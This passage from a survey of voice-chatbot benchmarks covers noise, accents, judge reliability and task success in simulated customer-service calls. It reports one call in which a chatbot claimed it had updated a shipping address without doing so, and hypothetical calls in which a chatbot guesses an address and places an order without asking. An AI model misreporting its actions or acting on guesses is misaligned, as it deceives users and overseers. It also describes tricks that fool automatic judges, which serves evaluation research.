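If two GPT-4o replies to the same clean recording also had a similarity of 0.35, the changes to the audio had no measurable effect on its consistency, whereas a similarity of 0.80 would mean the effect was large. SALMONN's 0.68 is equally hard to interpret, since it would be a poor result for a model that always gives the same reply to the same recording. Li and colleagues reduce the variation between runs in their own benchmark by making the models choose the most likely next word at every step, but the chatbots that customers talk to don't usually run this way.

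Using GPT-4o as the judge also matters because it was rating its own replies. On clean audio, it scored them 0.87 points higher than Gemini's, while the students scored them 0.41 points higher. The larger gap is consistent with a preference for its own style, although a comparison of six models can't prove one.

Yang and colleagues published the study in 2025, and newer models have since replaced all six, so the scores don't describe current models. The measures can still conflict for any chatbot that phrases good answers in different ways.

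### Recent scores and the conditions they cover

VoiceBench is now a common test of the content of replies. Chen and colleagues' 2026 version has 6,783 spoken requests in eight tasks, covering general knowledge, following instructions and safety. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o mini rates answers to open questions, and programs check multiple-choice answers, required formats and refusals. The 2024 overall score is an unweighted average of the task scores, with ratings from 1 to 5 multiplied by 20, so an assistant that always gets the worst rating on a task still gets 20 points for it.

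Recent models score high. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 93.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 88.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scores 83.4, though this average may leave out parts of the official total. Models that can listen and speak at the same time score lower. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports 55.1 for Nvidia's model and 76.1 for MiniCPM-o 4.5, but another group tested MiniCPM-o with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

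A high overall score on VoiceBench is only weak evidence of robustness. The score covers some real recordings from people's own devices and some requests in regional accents, but not the tests with added noise, echo or altered voices. In the 2024 tests, speakers' mistakes also lowered the ratings. Averaged over six assistants, mispronounced words lowered ratings by 20% compared with clean speech, self-corrections such as "the nocebo I mean, the placebo phenomenon" by 13%, and grammatical errors by 3%. A cascade of Whisper and Llama held up best, as it did in noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that transcription removes some of the noise before the language model receives the request.

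Synthetic voices made the assistants look better here too. Chen and colleagues compared six assistants on real and synthetic versions of the same questions, and all six did better on the synthetic ones. VITA's rating, for example, rose from 2.15 to 3.21.

TELEVAL includes a more systematic stress test, with 11 acoustic conditions:

| Conditions | Levels |
|---|---|
| White noise, babble, one background speaker, several background speakers, everyday noise, everyday noise with echo | SNR of −5, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB |
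| Echo | dies away in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Distance from the microphone | 1 to 5 metres |
| Packet loss | 10% to 50% |
| Clipping | six strengths |
| Low-pass filter (removes high frequencies) | cut-off from 100 to 800 hertz |

The 11 conditions have 65 settings in total, and the 19,500 recordings average 300 per setting. Many settings are harsher than a normal call. For example, a filter at 800 hertz removes most of the sound that distinguishes consonants.

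In the worst settings, Mimo-Audio-Instruct answered 57.0% of the questions correctly, Qwen3-Omni 50.2% and GPT-4o's audio version 38.8%. A program marks an answer correct if its text contains one of the accepted phrases, so the stress test measures factual correctness. TELEVAL's tests of whether a reply suits the speaker do not use the 11 conditions, so the results don't show, for example, whether noise makes a chatbot less likely to notice that a caller is upset.

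Even without that added stress, the models rarely adapted to what they heard. In one task, the user coughs, sneezes, laughs or clears their throat before or after a question, and a good reply answers the question and responds to the sound. Eleven of the twelve models scored below 3 out of 100. The scale makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because Li and colleagues square the ratings, so 3 out of 5 becomes 36 points instead of 60.

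Li and colleagues also asked three of the models to classify sound cues. These models named the cues well but were much worse at using them in conversation, so recognising the sound wasn't their main obstacle. Kimi-Audio sometimes just told users that they had sneezed, without answering the question. The researchers call this failure the "Caption Trap".

It is debatable whether a chatbot should comment on a cough at all. Someone ordering a delivery may find the comment intrusive. Li and colleagues say that their tasks are diagnostic and don't set a rule for every conversation. A low score on this task is therefore a much weaker reason to reject a delivery chatbot than getting a street number wrong.

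Other benchmarks use detailed checklists instead of a general rating. In Scale AI's Audio MultiChallenge, people speak over several turns with hesitations, interruptions and background noise, and the system's final reply is checked against a list of specific requirements. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports that GPT-Realtime-2, which scored 83.4 on VoiceBench, scored only 50.3% on this test. The two scores can't be compared directly, but Audio MultiChallenge clearly leaves more room to distinguish between good systems.

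### Asking when information is missing

Most of these benchmarks assume that the request contains enough information for an answer. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when it doesn't. They started with 2,000 spoken questions from two datasets and made two altered versions of each. In one version, silence or noise covers an unimportant word such as "the". In the other, the silence or noise covers the words that contain the answer, and human listeners confirmed that the question had become unanswerable.

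The score has two parts. Task competence, C, is the share of correct answers when the question is answerable. Repair, R, is the average score when it isn't. A reply that identifies what is missing and asks for it gets 1, a general "I don't know" gets 0.5, and anything else gets 0. The two are combined in the evaluability awareness and repair (EAR) score:

EAR = 2 × C × R ÷ (C + R)

This is a harmonic mean, so a high value on one part can't make up for a very low value on the other. A model that answers everything has R = 0 and an EAR of 0. A model that asks for a repetition every time has C = 0 and also gets 0. These are the results for three of the seven models, with all scores out of 100:

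| Model | First dataset: C | R | EAR | Second dataset: C | R | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

Qwen2.5-Omni answered about three quarters of the first set correctly and almost never asked when the answer was missing. Gemini was far ahead of GPT-4o on the first set but well behind on the second, where the recordings are longer and the sound is worse. How often a model asks therefore seems to depend heavily on the type of material.

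The repair score is ambiguous in the middle of its range. GPT-4o's 25.4 could mean that it asked a specific question a quarter of the time, or that it said "I don't know" half the time. For a delivery chatbot these are very different results, because only a specific question, such as "Which number on Oak Street?", helps complete the order. Needless questions are also hard to detect, since they lower C just as wrong answers do. A tester should report both rates separately.

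*Pardon?* removes the information completely, but a misheard number is harder to notice than a missing one. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) addresses mishearing with a system that estimates, for each recognised word, how likely a repetition is to improve the transcript. The system then asks the user to repeat only the doubtful part. Delivering the package to the right address still depends on the rest of the conversation.

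### How well judges agree with people

Developers usually check a model judge against human ratings, but people also disagree with each other. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 replies as appropriate. If they chose the replies at random, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

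Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two people agree on 88% of the replies and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. If each had marked half the replies as appropriate, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76.

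Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, used kappa to check a benchmark for safety judges. They took 100 harmless spoken dialogues and had GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to include harmful content of eight kinds, at five levels of severity, which produced 24,000 dialogues. Five people then rated a sample of 160. On average they recognised 97% of the harmful dialogues but marked 15% of the harmless ones as harmful. Their agreement with the intended labels works out at about 92.5%, with about 54% expected by chance, which gives the reported kappa of 0.84.

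Agreement was lower on finer distinctions. Ivry and Watanabe measured agreement on severity with a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. It was 0.80 over all 160 dialogues but 0.58 on those that both the rater and the label classed as harmful, so much of the high overall agreement came from the easier decision between harmful and harmless. The same can happen with any judge of appropriateness if the test contains many obviously good and obviously terrible replies.

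In TELEVAL, GPT-4o's ratings had rank correlations with the average human rating of 0.83 for empathetic replies, 0.78 for casual conversation and 0.77 for replies in the user's dialect. The average correlations between two individual people were 0.75, 0.81 and 0.93 respectively. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on empathy and casual conversation, but clearly less well on dialect. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o, because the average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating.

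A judge's verdicts also depend on how the tester sets it up. Ivry and Watanabe compared 24 combinations of judge and input. Three audio models received the audio, a transcript or both, and a text-only model received just the transcript. The transcripts were either correct or came from a large or small version of Whisper. They also tried five ways of wording the instructions and measured two things:

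- **Sensitivity:** how far the average safety score falls between harmless dialogues and the least noticeable level of harm.
- **Specificity:** the share of pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order.

The instructions that gave the best sensitivity led judges to detect harm but rate mild and severe cases much alike. Those that gave the best specificity made judges respond very little to mild harm. Adding audio to the transcript helped some judges and interfered with others. As with judges of transcripts, a tester should therefore use the same set-up for the clean and stressed runs, including the instructions and the transcription software.

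The synthetic voice itself had a small effect on safety scores. When Ivry and Watanabe had a speech synthesiser repeat a harmless turn word for word, scores rose by 0.014 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is too small to matter when differences are large, but it could affect a close comparison between real and synthetic speech.

### Replies that fool automatic judges

An automatic judge's scores can agree well with people's on ordinary replies and still be absurdly wrong on unusual ones. Vasselli and colleagues tested this with attacks, which are programs that spoil a good reply or replace it with a bad one. Some add a label such as "teacher:" at the start. Others give a stock answer such as "I don't know, what do you think?", scramble the words, or repeat what the other person just said. An attack succeeds if the judge doesn't score the original reply higher than the altered one.

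The table shows the results on everyday conversations. Kendall's tau measures how similarly the judge and people rank replies, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. UniEval is a smaller model trained to evaluate text.

| Judge | Agreement with people (tau) | Fooled by speaker labels | Fooled by repetition | Fooled on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single score | 0.56 | 27% | 6% | 10% |
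| GPT-4o, weighted score | 0.53 | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5, single score | 0.51 | 11% | 48% | 17% |
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7% | 76% | 23% |

The two versions of GPT-4o agree with people almost equally well, but speaker labels fool the first nine times as often. The first version outputs one number from 1 to 5. The second averages the five possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one:

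Weighted score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Whole-number scores often tie the good reply with the spoiled one, and the weighted score breaks most of these ties. All the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may resist these particular tricks. Testing whether they do requires more than measuring how often they agree with people on ordinary replies.

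Two of the tricks can be good replies from a voice chatbot. Vasselli and colleagues include "I'm sorry, can you repeat" among the stock answers they treat as bad. It is unhelpful in a typed chat but may be the best reply on a noisy line. Repeating the user's words adds nothing to a casual conversation, but a confirmation such as "a package to fifteen Oak Street, is that right?" lets the user catch a mistake. To score these replies fairly, a judge needs to know how clearly the system could hear the request. A judge that reads only a perfect transcript will tend to treat a sensible question as a failure to listen.

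### What a transcript leaves out

Many evaluations also give the judge only a written version of the chatbot's reply. VoiceBench does this because some of the models it covers can't speak. Judging text is cheaper and makes different systems easier to compare, but it leaves out pronunciation, tone and sound quality, and sometimes even the words the user heard.

When a model produces text and speech together, the words in the two can differ. Li and colleagues transcribed the spoken replies and computed a consistency score, 1 minus the error rate between the transcript and the model's text. Most models scored above 90%. Mimo-Audio-Instruct, which had the best answers in the stress test, scored 31.6%, and its speech had the lowest sound quality of the twelve models. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in transcribing poor audio. Either way, a judge that reads the text would give high marks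 to answers that many users could not have heard correctly.

Even judges that receive the audio assess tone poorly. Wizwand's *Speech Quality Assessment on SPEAKBENCH*, a secondary source that collects benchmark results, lists how well different judges match human preferences between spoken replies. On tone and similar cues, people's agreement with each other scored 82, compared with 25 for guessing. A judge given only the transcript scored 30, and one given only the audio scored 21. On voice quality, the audio judge scored 46 and the transcript judge 40, while people reached 60.

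For now, testers who care about tone need human listeners for at least part of the test. Those listeners should hear the same audio as the user, including any noise on the line, because a reply that is clear in a quiet office may be impossible to follow in a café.

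## Task success and the conduct of the whole conversation

A chatbot can give a perfect reply and still fail to complete the caller's task. It may ask "Did you say fifteen or fifty?", hear the answer correctly and then never place the order. In one call that Ray and colleagues reviewed for *τ-Voice*, the chatbot told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. A judge who saw only that reply would probably rate it highly, because the error shows only in the database. Testers therefore also score whole conversations on what the system did, what it did wrong along the way, and how much work it left to the caller.

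### Five versions of the delivery call

Ivry and colleagues propose a procedure for this called TRACE, after its five steps (task, recording, acoustics, comparison and effects). Before the test, the tester writes down the goal, here exactly one active order for 15 Oak Street, and sets limits on time and turns. The tester also prohibits the chatbot from placing a wrong order, even if it later cancels the order, and from ordering before the user has supplied the number.

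Goal attainment means the chatbot reaches the requested result within the limits. A violation is any prohibited action. A task succeeds if the chatbot attains the goal without any violations. A recovery attempt starts when the chatbot asks for clarification or the user corrects it, and is complete when the chatbot uses the new information to continue the task. User effort is the number of extra turns the user needs after the first request.

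Ivry and colleagues apply these definitions to five invented calls. In three of them, silence replaces the word "fifteen".

| Call | Audio | What happens | Goal attained | Violation | Recovery | Task success | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | The chatbot places the correct order | yes | no | no attempt | yes | 0 |
| 2 | Number removed | It asks, the user answers, and it places the correct order | yes | no | completed | yes | 1 |
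| 3 | Original | It places a wrong order, the user objects, and it replaces the order | yes | yes | completed | no | 1 |
| 4 | Number removed | It asks, the user refuses to go on, and it orders nothing | no | no | incomplete | no | 1 |
| 5 | Number removed | It guesses "fifteen" and orders without asking | yes | yes | no attempt | no | 0 |

Calls 3 and 5 fail even though both end with the correct order in the database. Failing call 5 is clearly right, since a chatbot that guesses will send the next package to the wrong house. Failing call 3 is more debatable. Cancelling a delivery order within a minute may cost nothing, while a bank transfer to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse, so the list of prohibited actions should depend on what the company can undo.

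The earlier hypothetical example, in which successes fell from nine calls in ten to six, is made up of calls like these. With the original audio, nine calls go like call 1 and one goes like call 3. With the number removed, six go like call 2, two like call 4 and two like call 5.

| Measure | Original audio | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal attainment | 100% | 80% |
| Violations | 10% | 20% |
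| Recovery completed | 1 of 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Task success | 90% | 60% |
| Extra user turns per call | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Task success drops by 30 points, but checking only the final orders would show a drop of 20, because the two lucky guesses would count as successes. The four failures also need different fixes, since in two calls the chatbot should have asked for the number, and in the other two it did ask but the user gave up. Ivry and colleagues count abandoned calls as failures, which seems right, since leaving them out would favor a chatbot that drives callers away.

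The recovery rate can mislead on its own because it excludes calls without an attempt. If the chatbot had also guessed in the two abandoned calls, its recovery rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, but its violation rate would have doubled to 40%.

These counts are hypothetical, and nobody has yet published a TRACE test of real systems. The example also adds no stress to the user's answer to the clarifying question. A caller on a noisy street would have to repeat "fifteen" through the same noise, so real recoveries would probably take more turns and fail more often.

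### Customer service calls in *τ-Voice*

*τ-Voice*, from March 2026, measures task completion in much longer conversations. It has 278 customer service tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecoms company. A language model plays the customer, and a speech synthesiser reads its lines in one of seven voices, each with its own personality and way of speaking. The connection is full duplex, so both sides can talk at the same time. After the call, a program compares the final database with the correct one, and a model judge checks whether the chatbot told the customer what it was supposed to.

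OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in typed conversations. On clean audio, the voice systems completed between 31% (Google's) and 51% (xAI's), with OpenAI's at 49%. Under realistic conditions, they completed 26% to 38%.

Most of the gap from 85% was therefore already present on clean audio. But that part of the gap isn't due to sound alone, because GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, while the voice systems had to respond in real time. GPT-4.1, a text model without that kind of reasoning, completed 54% of tasks, only three points more than xAI's voice system on clean audio.

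Ray and colleagues also added the stresses to the shop tasks one at a time. Here "noise" includes muffled speech and dropped audio, and "turn-taking" includes interruptions, coughs, remarks to other people and short acknowledgements such as "mm-hmm".

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise only | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents only | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
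| Turn-taking only | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

On average, accents lowered scores the most and noise the least, but the averages don't describe any single system well. Accents lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by one, while the customer's interruptions and coughs lowered Google's score by 11 points and didn't lower xAI's.

xAI also did better with all three stresses than with accents alone, 39% against 30%. Ray and colleagues suggest that the other two partly compensate for the accents. Chance seems a likelier explanation, since nine points on 114 tasks is about ten tasks. When they pooled two runs of the shop tasks, the best clean score was 68% instead of 71%, so repeating the test changes the scores by at least a few points.

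### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

Two reviewers looked for the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls. Of these, 43 came from tasks that text models could do but most voice systems failed even on clean audio. The other 48 came from tasks that most voice systems completed on clean audio but failed under realistic conditions. The reviewers initially agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion.

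| First serious error | Failed on clean audio | Failed only under realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reasoned badly | 13 | 16 |
| Chatbot misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Chatbot invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Chatbot stopped responding or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated customer made the error | 9 | 5 |

Mishearing started only a third of the failures in the second group, even though added stress had made these tasks harder. A better recogniser would probably still help more than this suggests, because one early mistake can block everything after it. Most often, the chatbot could not identify the customer because it got a name or email address wrong, even when the customer spelled it letter by letter. It then could not look up the order, and every later step failed too.

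### Talking at the right time

A chatbot also has to decide when to speak and when to act. Suppose the user gives a house number as "fifty, sorry, fifteen" and the chatbot places the order after "fifty". The package goes to the wrong house even though the chatbot heard every word correctly up to that point. Ivry and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which a premature tool call kept the old destination even though the user then corrected it.

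*τ-Voice* has four measures of timing. Delay averages how long the chatbot takes to answer and how long it takes to stop when the customer interrupts. Responsiveness averages the share of customer turns that get an answer and the share of interruptions after which the chatbot stops within two seconds. The interruption rate is the number of times the chatbot starts talking before the customer has finished, per 100 customer turns. Selectivity is how often it correctly ignores coughs, acknowledgements and remarks meant for someone else. These are the results under realistic conditions:

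| System | Delay | Responsiveness | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI's system answered almost every sound, which explains both its perfect responsiveness and its very low selectivity. xAI's system completed the most tasks but cut customers off in most of their turns, which a buyer would not learn from completion rates alone.

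A short delay can also be misleading. A chatbot that starts replying before the customer has finished speaking seems fast, so Ivry and colleagues recommend reporting premature replies separately instead of including them in the average delay.

### Newer systems on similar tasks

*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), published by the same group in September 2026, adapted 150 of these customer service tasks to six languages, including English, and tested three newer voice models. Two of the models ran both with little reasoning and with a lot. The table shows averages over the six languages. Interruptions and missed replies each count at most once per call here, so their rates can't be compared with those from *τ-Voice*.

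| System | Tasks completed | Calls with an interruption by the chatbot | Calls with a late or missed response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, little reasoning | 41% | 81% | 8% | 1.12 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, much reasoning | 56% | 90% | 28% | 1.42 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, little reasoning | 36% | 75% | 48% | 1.34 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, much reasoning | 54% | 80% | 77% | 1.82 s |
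| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 75% | 89% | 10% | 1.20 s |

Grok, from xAI, completed by far the most tasks. Voice systems have clearly improved, but the rise from 51% in *τ-Voice* to 75% in this test doesn't measure progress exactly, because this test used fewer tasks, a different simulated customer and perhaps different noise.

More reasoning raised the completion rates of the other two models by 15 to 18 points but also made them miss or delay more responses. Grok's calls lasted 24.7 minutes on average, compared with 12 to 14 for the others. TRACE would probably record much of that difference as user effort. A 25-minute call is a poor result for someone who only wants to send a package, even if the order is right.

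### Two pass marks in *EVA-Bench*

*EVA-Bench*, from May 2026, combines the outcome and the conduct of the call in its pass rules. Its 213 scenarios come from an airline (50), a company's IT support (80) and the personnel department of a healthcare provider (83). In these scenarios, which ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (2026) describes, the simulated caller follows a decision tree that specifies when to push back, accept an alternative or hang up. The caller may hang up only after getting evidence such as a confirmation number. Some callers ask for something impossible, and others try to access records they aren't allowed to see. Every scenario has exactly one correct outcome, and at least one of three leading text models could reach it.

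A conversation passes on accuracy or on experience only if it meets all three conditions for that part:

| Part | Measure | Who or what scores it | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Task completion | Program that compares the final database with the correct one | exact match |
| Accuracy | Faithfulness to rules and facts | Model judge | at least 0.5 |
| Accuracy | Correct pronunciation of codes, names and amounts | Audio model judge | at least 0.95 |
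| Experience | Turn-taking | Program that reads the timestamps | at least 0.8 |
| Experience | Progress towards a solution | Model judge | at least 0.5 |
| Experience | Conciseness | Model judge | at least 0.5 |

The faithfulness condition catches some of the failures that TRACE counts as violations. If a chatbot correctly guesses a street number that the caller never gave, the database contains no error, and only the judge can detect the guess.

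Bogavelli and colleagues had humans check these judges. On the full rating scales, the kappa between judge and human was 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 between two human linguists. Agreement on whether a call met the pass mark was weakest for progress, with a kappa of 0.66 between judge and human and 0.55 between humans. People don't agree very well on whether a call is making progress, so small differences in the experience score mean little.

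### One success, any success, every success

Each of the 12 systems went through every scenario five times, and Bogavelli and colleagues summarise the results in three ways. With k trials per scenario:

pass@1 = successful trials ÷ all trials

pass@k = scenarios with at least one success ÷ all scenarios

pass^k = average over scenarios of (success rate in that scenario)^k

If a chatbot delivers the package correctly in four of five trials, its pass@1 for that scenario is 0.8. Its pass@5 is 1, because it succeeded at least once. Its pass^5 is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, which estimates the chance that five new trials would all succeed.

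These are the results for four of the systems. The first three columns of percentages after task completion refer to the accuracy pass.

| System | Task completion | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Experience, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade: Nova-3, GPT-5.4, Sonic 3 | 61% | 50% | 81% | 22% | 1% |
| Cascade: Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash, ElevenLabs voice | 74% | 49% | 73% | 27% | 2% |
| Cascade: Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B, Voxtral | 42% | 21% | 52% | 3% | 27% |
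| Speech-to-speech: GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 74% | 47% | 71% | 28% | 57% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the correct state in 74% of its conversations but passed the accuracy measure in only 47%. In more than a third of the calls where it completed the task, it broke a rule, misstated something or mispronounced an important detail. The GPT-5.4 cascade completed fewer tasks but made such errors in only about a sixth of them, so its accuracy pass rate was slightly higher.

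The best of the three summaries depends on the use. Pass@1 matters to a caller who rings once, while a company that wants to know whether a given type of request works dependably should look at pass^k. Pass@k is nearly useless as a measure of quality for a delivery service, because it counts five attempts as a success even if only one package reaches the right house. Across the 12 systems, the median gap between pass@5 and pass^5 on accuracy was 44 points.

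The pass^5 figures are probably still too high. With only five trials, a lucky run raises the estimate more than an unlucky one lowers it. If a scenario's true chance of success is one half, the formula gives 0.11 on average, but the chance of five successes in a row is 0.03.

No system exceeded 50% on both accuracy and experience, mostly because the accurate cascades were slow. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to answer when they needed a tool. Bogavelli and colleagues used default settings and left out common tricks such as having the chatbot say something while it waits, so a developer could probably improve the very low experience scores a good deal.

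### Noise and accent in *EVA-Bench*

The stress test repeated 90 of the scenarios three times each with a French-accented caller, with coffee shop noise and with both. The accent lowered task completion in the cascades by 10 points on average and by 17 in the worst case. In the speech-to-speech systems, none of 27 comparisons showed a significant loss of accuracy. Noise lowered task completion by 10 points in the cascades and by 4 in the speech-to-speech systems. The larger losses in the cascades are consistent with the finding that cascades which transcribed names and codes well also completed more tasks.

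Speech-to-speech systems had more trouble with the conduct of the call, and their pass rate for experience fell by 16 points in noise. The cascades' experience scores hardly changed because most were already close to zero. On the turn-taking score, which runs from 0 to 1 and was not already near zero, the cascades lost 0.12 in noise and the speech-to-speech systems lost 0.08.

Individual systems again varied widely around the averages. In the most robust cascade, 11% of the comparisons between clean and stressed scores showed a significant loss, compared with 87% in the least robust. The two most robust cascades were like the speech-to-speech systems in that their scores fell mainly on experience.

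### Other languages

*EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, December 2026) presented results in nine languages. The figures come from Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a French summary that AI agents wrote and published without a human reading it first, so they deserve some caution. All six systems tested did worse than in English, by an average of 17 points for accuracy and 11 for experience. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and only 6 in German. Of 384 measured differences, 153 were significantly negative.

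English scores have risen quickly if the pass rules are still the same. The best system in May passed on accuracy in 50% of conversations, and Cartesia's Managed Agents now passes in 86%. In Japanese, however, Cartesia scores 32%, and a version of Gemini 3.8 Live leads with 50%. A company that chose its Japanese phone system by the English ranking would therefore not get the highest-scoring one.

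Le Fil IA also reports that Cartesia passes only 7% of the scenarios in all nine languages and that no system exceeds 12%. These results sound worse than they are because, like pass^k, they count a scenario only if the system passes it every time. A system that passed 75% of scenarios in each language, with failures independent across languages, would pass only about 7.5% in all nine.

*τ-Multilingual* found a similar pattern with other systems. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within 3.2 points of English, but it was 8.4 points lower in Mandarin and 14.7 points lower in Korean. Much of the loss came from failures to identify the customer. The GPT and Gemini systems found the right record in 81% to 85% of English calls and in 26% to 56% of Korean ones. Korean callers gave their family name first, and the systems often entered it as the given name. Better speech recognition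 would not fix that mistake, since a system can recognize both names correctly and still put them in the wrong fields.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about accents

*τ-Voice* found that accents did more harm than any other stress to the three systems it tested, all of them speech-to-speech. *EVA-Bench* found no significant loss of accuracy from an accent in speech-to-speech systems. The results differ partly because the papers tested different products. xAI's system, which had the largest drop in *τ-Voice*, was not in *EVA-Bench*, and Google's system barely dropped in *τ-Voice* either.

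But both *τ-Voice* and *EVA-Bench* tested GPT-Realtime-1.5. With accents, it lost 11 points on the shop tasks in *τ-Voice* but showed no significant loss in *EVA-Bench*. *EVA-Bench* used a single French-accented voice, while *τ-Voice* used several accents. A system may well understand a French accent but struggle with another one.

Bogavelli and colleagues object that each accent in *τ-Voice* comes with its own persona, so a hurried or rambling way of talking could cause some of the drop. Their own test kept the persona the same across accents but changed the voice, because the provider didn't offer one voice in several accents. Neither test can therefore separate the effect of the accent from the effect of everything else that changed. Ray and colleagues call their accent results in *τ-Voice* indicative rather than definitive.

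A better test would use several voices for each accent, including American, all with the same persona and lines. This would show how much scores vary between speakers with the same accent. Until someone runs such a test, the large drop for xAI is a good reason to test that system with one's own callers, but it is weak evidence of how much accents matter in general.

### When someone else speaks

Another person in the room can change the request even when there is no background noise. If the user asks for fifteen Oak Street and someone behind them calls out "No, fifty", the chatbot may transcribe both numbers correctly and still treat the second as the user's correction.

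Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, built a benchmark for such third-party interruptions. They took recorded requests to voice assistants, had a language model write an interruption for each, and had a synthetic second voice speak it. The interruptions cover 26 situations, from useful corrections to unrelated remarks. The model being tested should use an interruption that helps the user reach their goal and ignore any other. The first test has 2,000 of these two-voice recordings. The second has 2,000 recordings in which one voice speaks both the request and the interruption, which is worded so that it could also be the user changing their mind. A model that tells speakers apart by voice should treat the added words as an interruption only in the first test.

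| Model | Handled the interruption as intended | Wrongly assumed an interruption by a second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained on interruptions | 82% | 86% |
| The same, also trained on single-voice copies and ordinary requests | 83% | 16% |

The existing models mostly treated two people as one. Training on interruptions taught the model to recognise typical wording, but it still made little use of who was speaking. Only the second test revealed this; on the first, the problem seemed to be solved. The model needed training examples that differed only in the speaker's voice.

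The untrained Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 24% to 37% when its instructions mentioned that several people were in the room, mainly because it then ignored second remarks indiscriminately. The fully trained model handled 60% of 100 clips of real multi-party speech as intended, compared with 17% before training. The clips included meetings, a television comedy and recordings made for the test.

These percentages depend on the policy that Lee and colleagues chose. GPT-4o followed it in only 21% of cases, yet a model judge rated its replies 4.06 out of 5 for helpfulness, close to the fully trained model's 4.16. The policy also may not suit every chatbot. A bystander who corrects the house number may be right, but the order belongs to the user, so asking the user to confirm the number is probably safer than following or ignoring the bystander.

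The benchmark also covers only the written reply, so it doesn't show whether a wrong order would follow. Lee and colleagues kept only the clips that Whisper transcribed without error, so it is still unclear how well models tell speakers apart in a noisy café.

### Whether simulated callers can stand in for real ones

Nearly all the results in this section come from calls made by a language model talking through a speech synthesiser, so they may not show how well chatbots serve people. The developers of both benchmarks checked their simulated callers. In *τ-Voice*, the simulated customer made the first serious error in 14 of the 91 failed calls. In *τ-Multilingual*, reviewers blamed it for only 5 of 104. *EVA-Bench* checks each call automatically and repeats it if the caller departed from its instructions, which happened in 12% of trials across four systems. Seven people also reviewed 50 of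 its airline calls and found them all realistic, natural-sounding and true to the caller's goal.

This is good evidence that the callers rarely spoil a test by making mistakes, but much weaker evidence about whether they are too easy to serve. *τ-Voice* reviewed only failed calls, so it could not identify calls that succeeded because the caller was unusually helpful. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their caller is more patient than a real customer and has a perfect memory. It also reads the chatbot's words as text, so it never mishears a confirmation code. The callers in *EVA-Bench* listen to the audio, but they rarely hesitate and don't systematically interrupt.

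Synthetic speech probably also inflates the systems' scores, as it did with children's voices and in *VoiceBench*. The simulated tools are also simpler than real ones. In *τ-Voice* they respond immediately, and in *EVA-Bench* they never fail the way a real order system sometimes does.

Some of the artificial conditions lower the scores. *EVA-Bench* left out optimisations that a company would use, and its simulated callers accept only one outcome, whereas a real customer might be happy with a different flight. The scores are therefore not certain to be too high overall. Neither benchmark has compared its scores with the success rates of real callers, so a completion rate of 75% should not be read as a forecast for a company's phone line.

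The unrealistic patience of simulated callers matters less when comparing two systems, or one system on clean and noisy audio, because the callers are equally patient in both cases. Comparisons can still mislead if a system handles a particular synthetic voice unusually well or badly, as the conflict over accents shows. Simulated callers are also the only practical way to repeat 213 scenarios five times for 12 systems, which takes more than 12,000 calls. A company can use them to find likely failures, then check the most serious ones, such as wrong addresses, with recordings of its own customers.

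## How attacks and defences are scored

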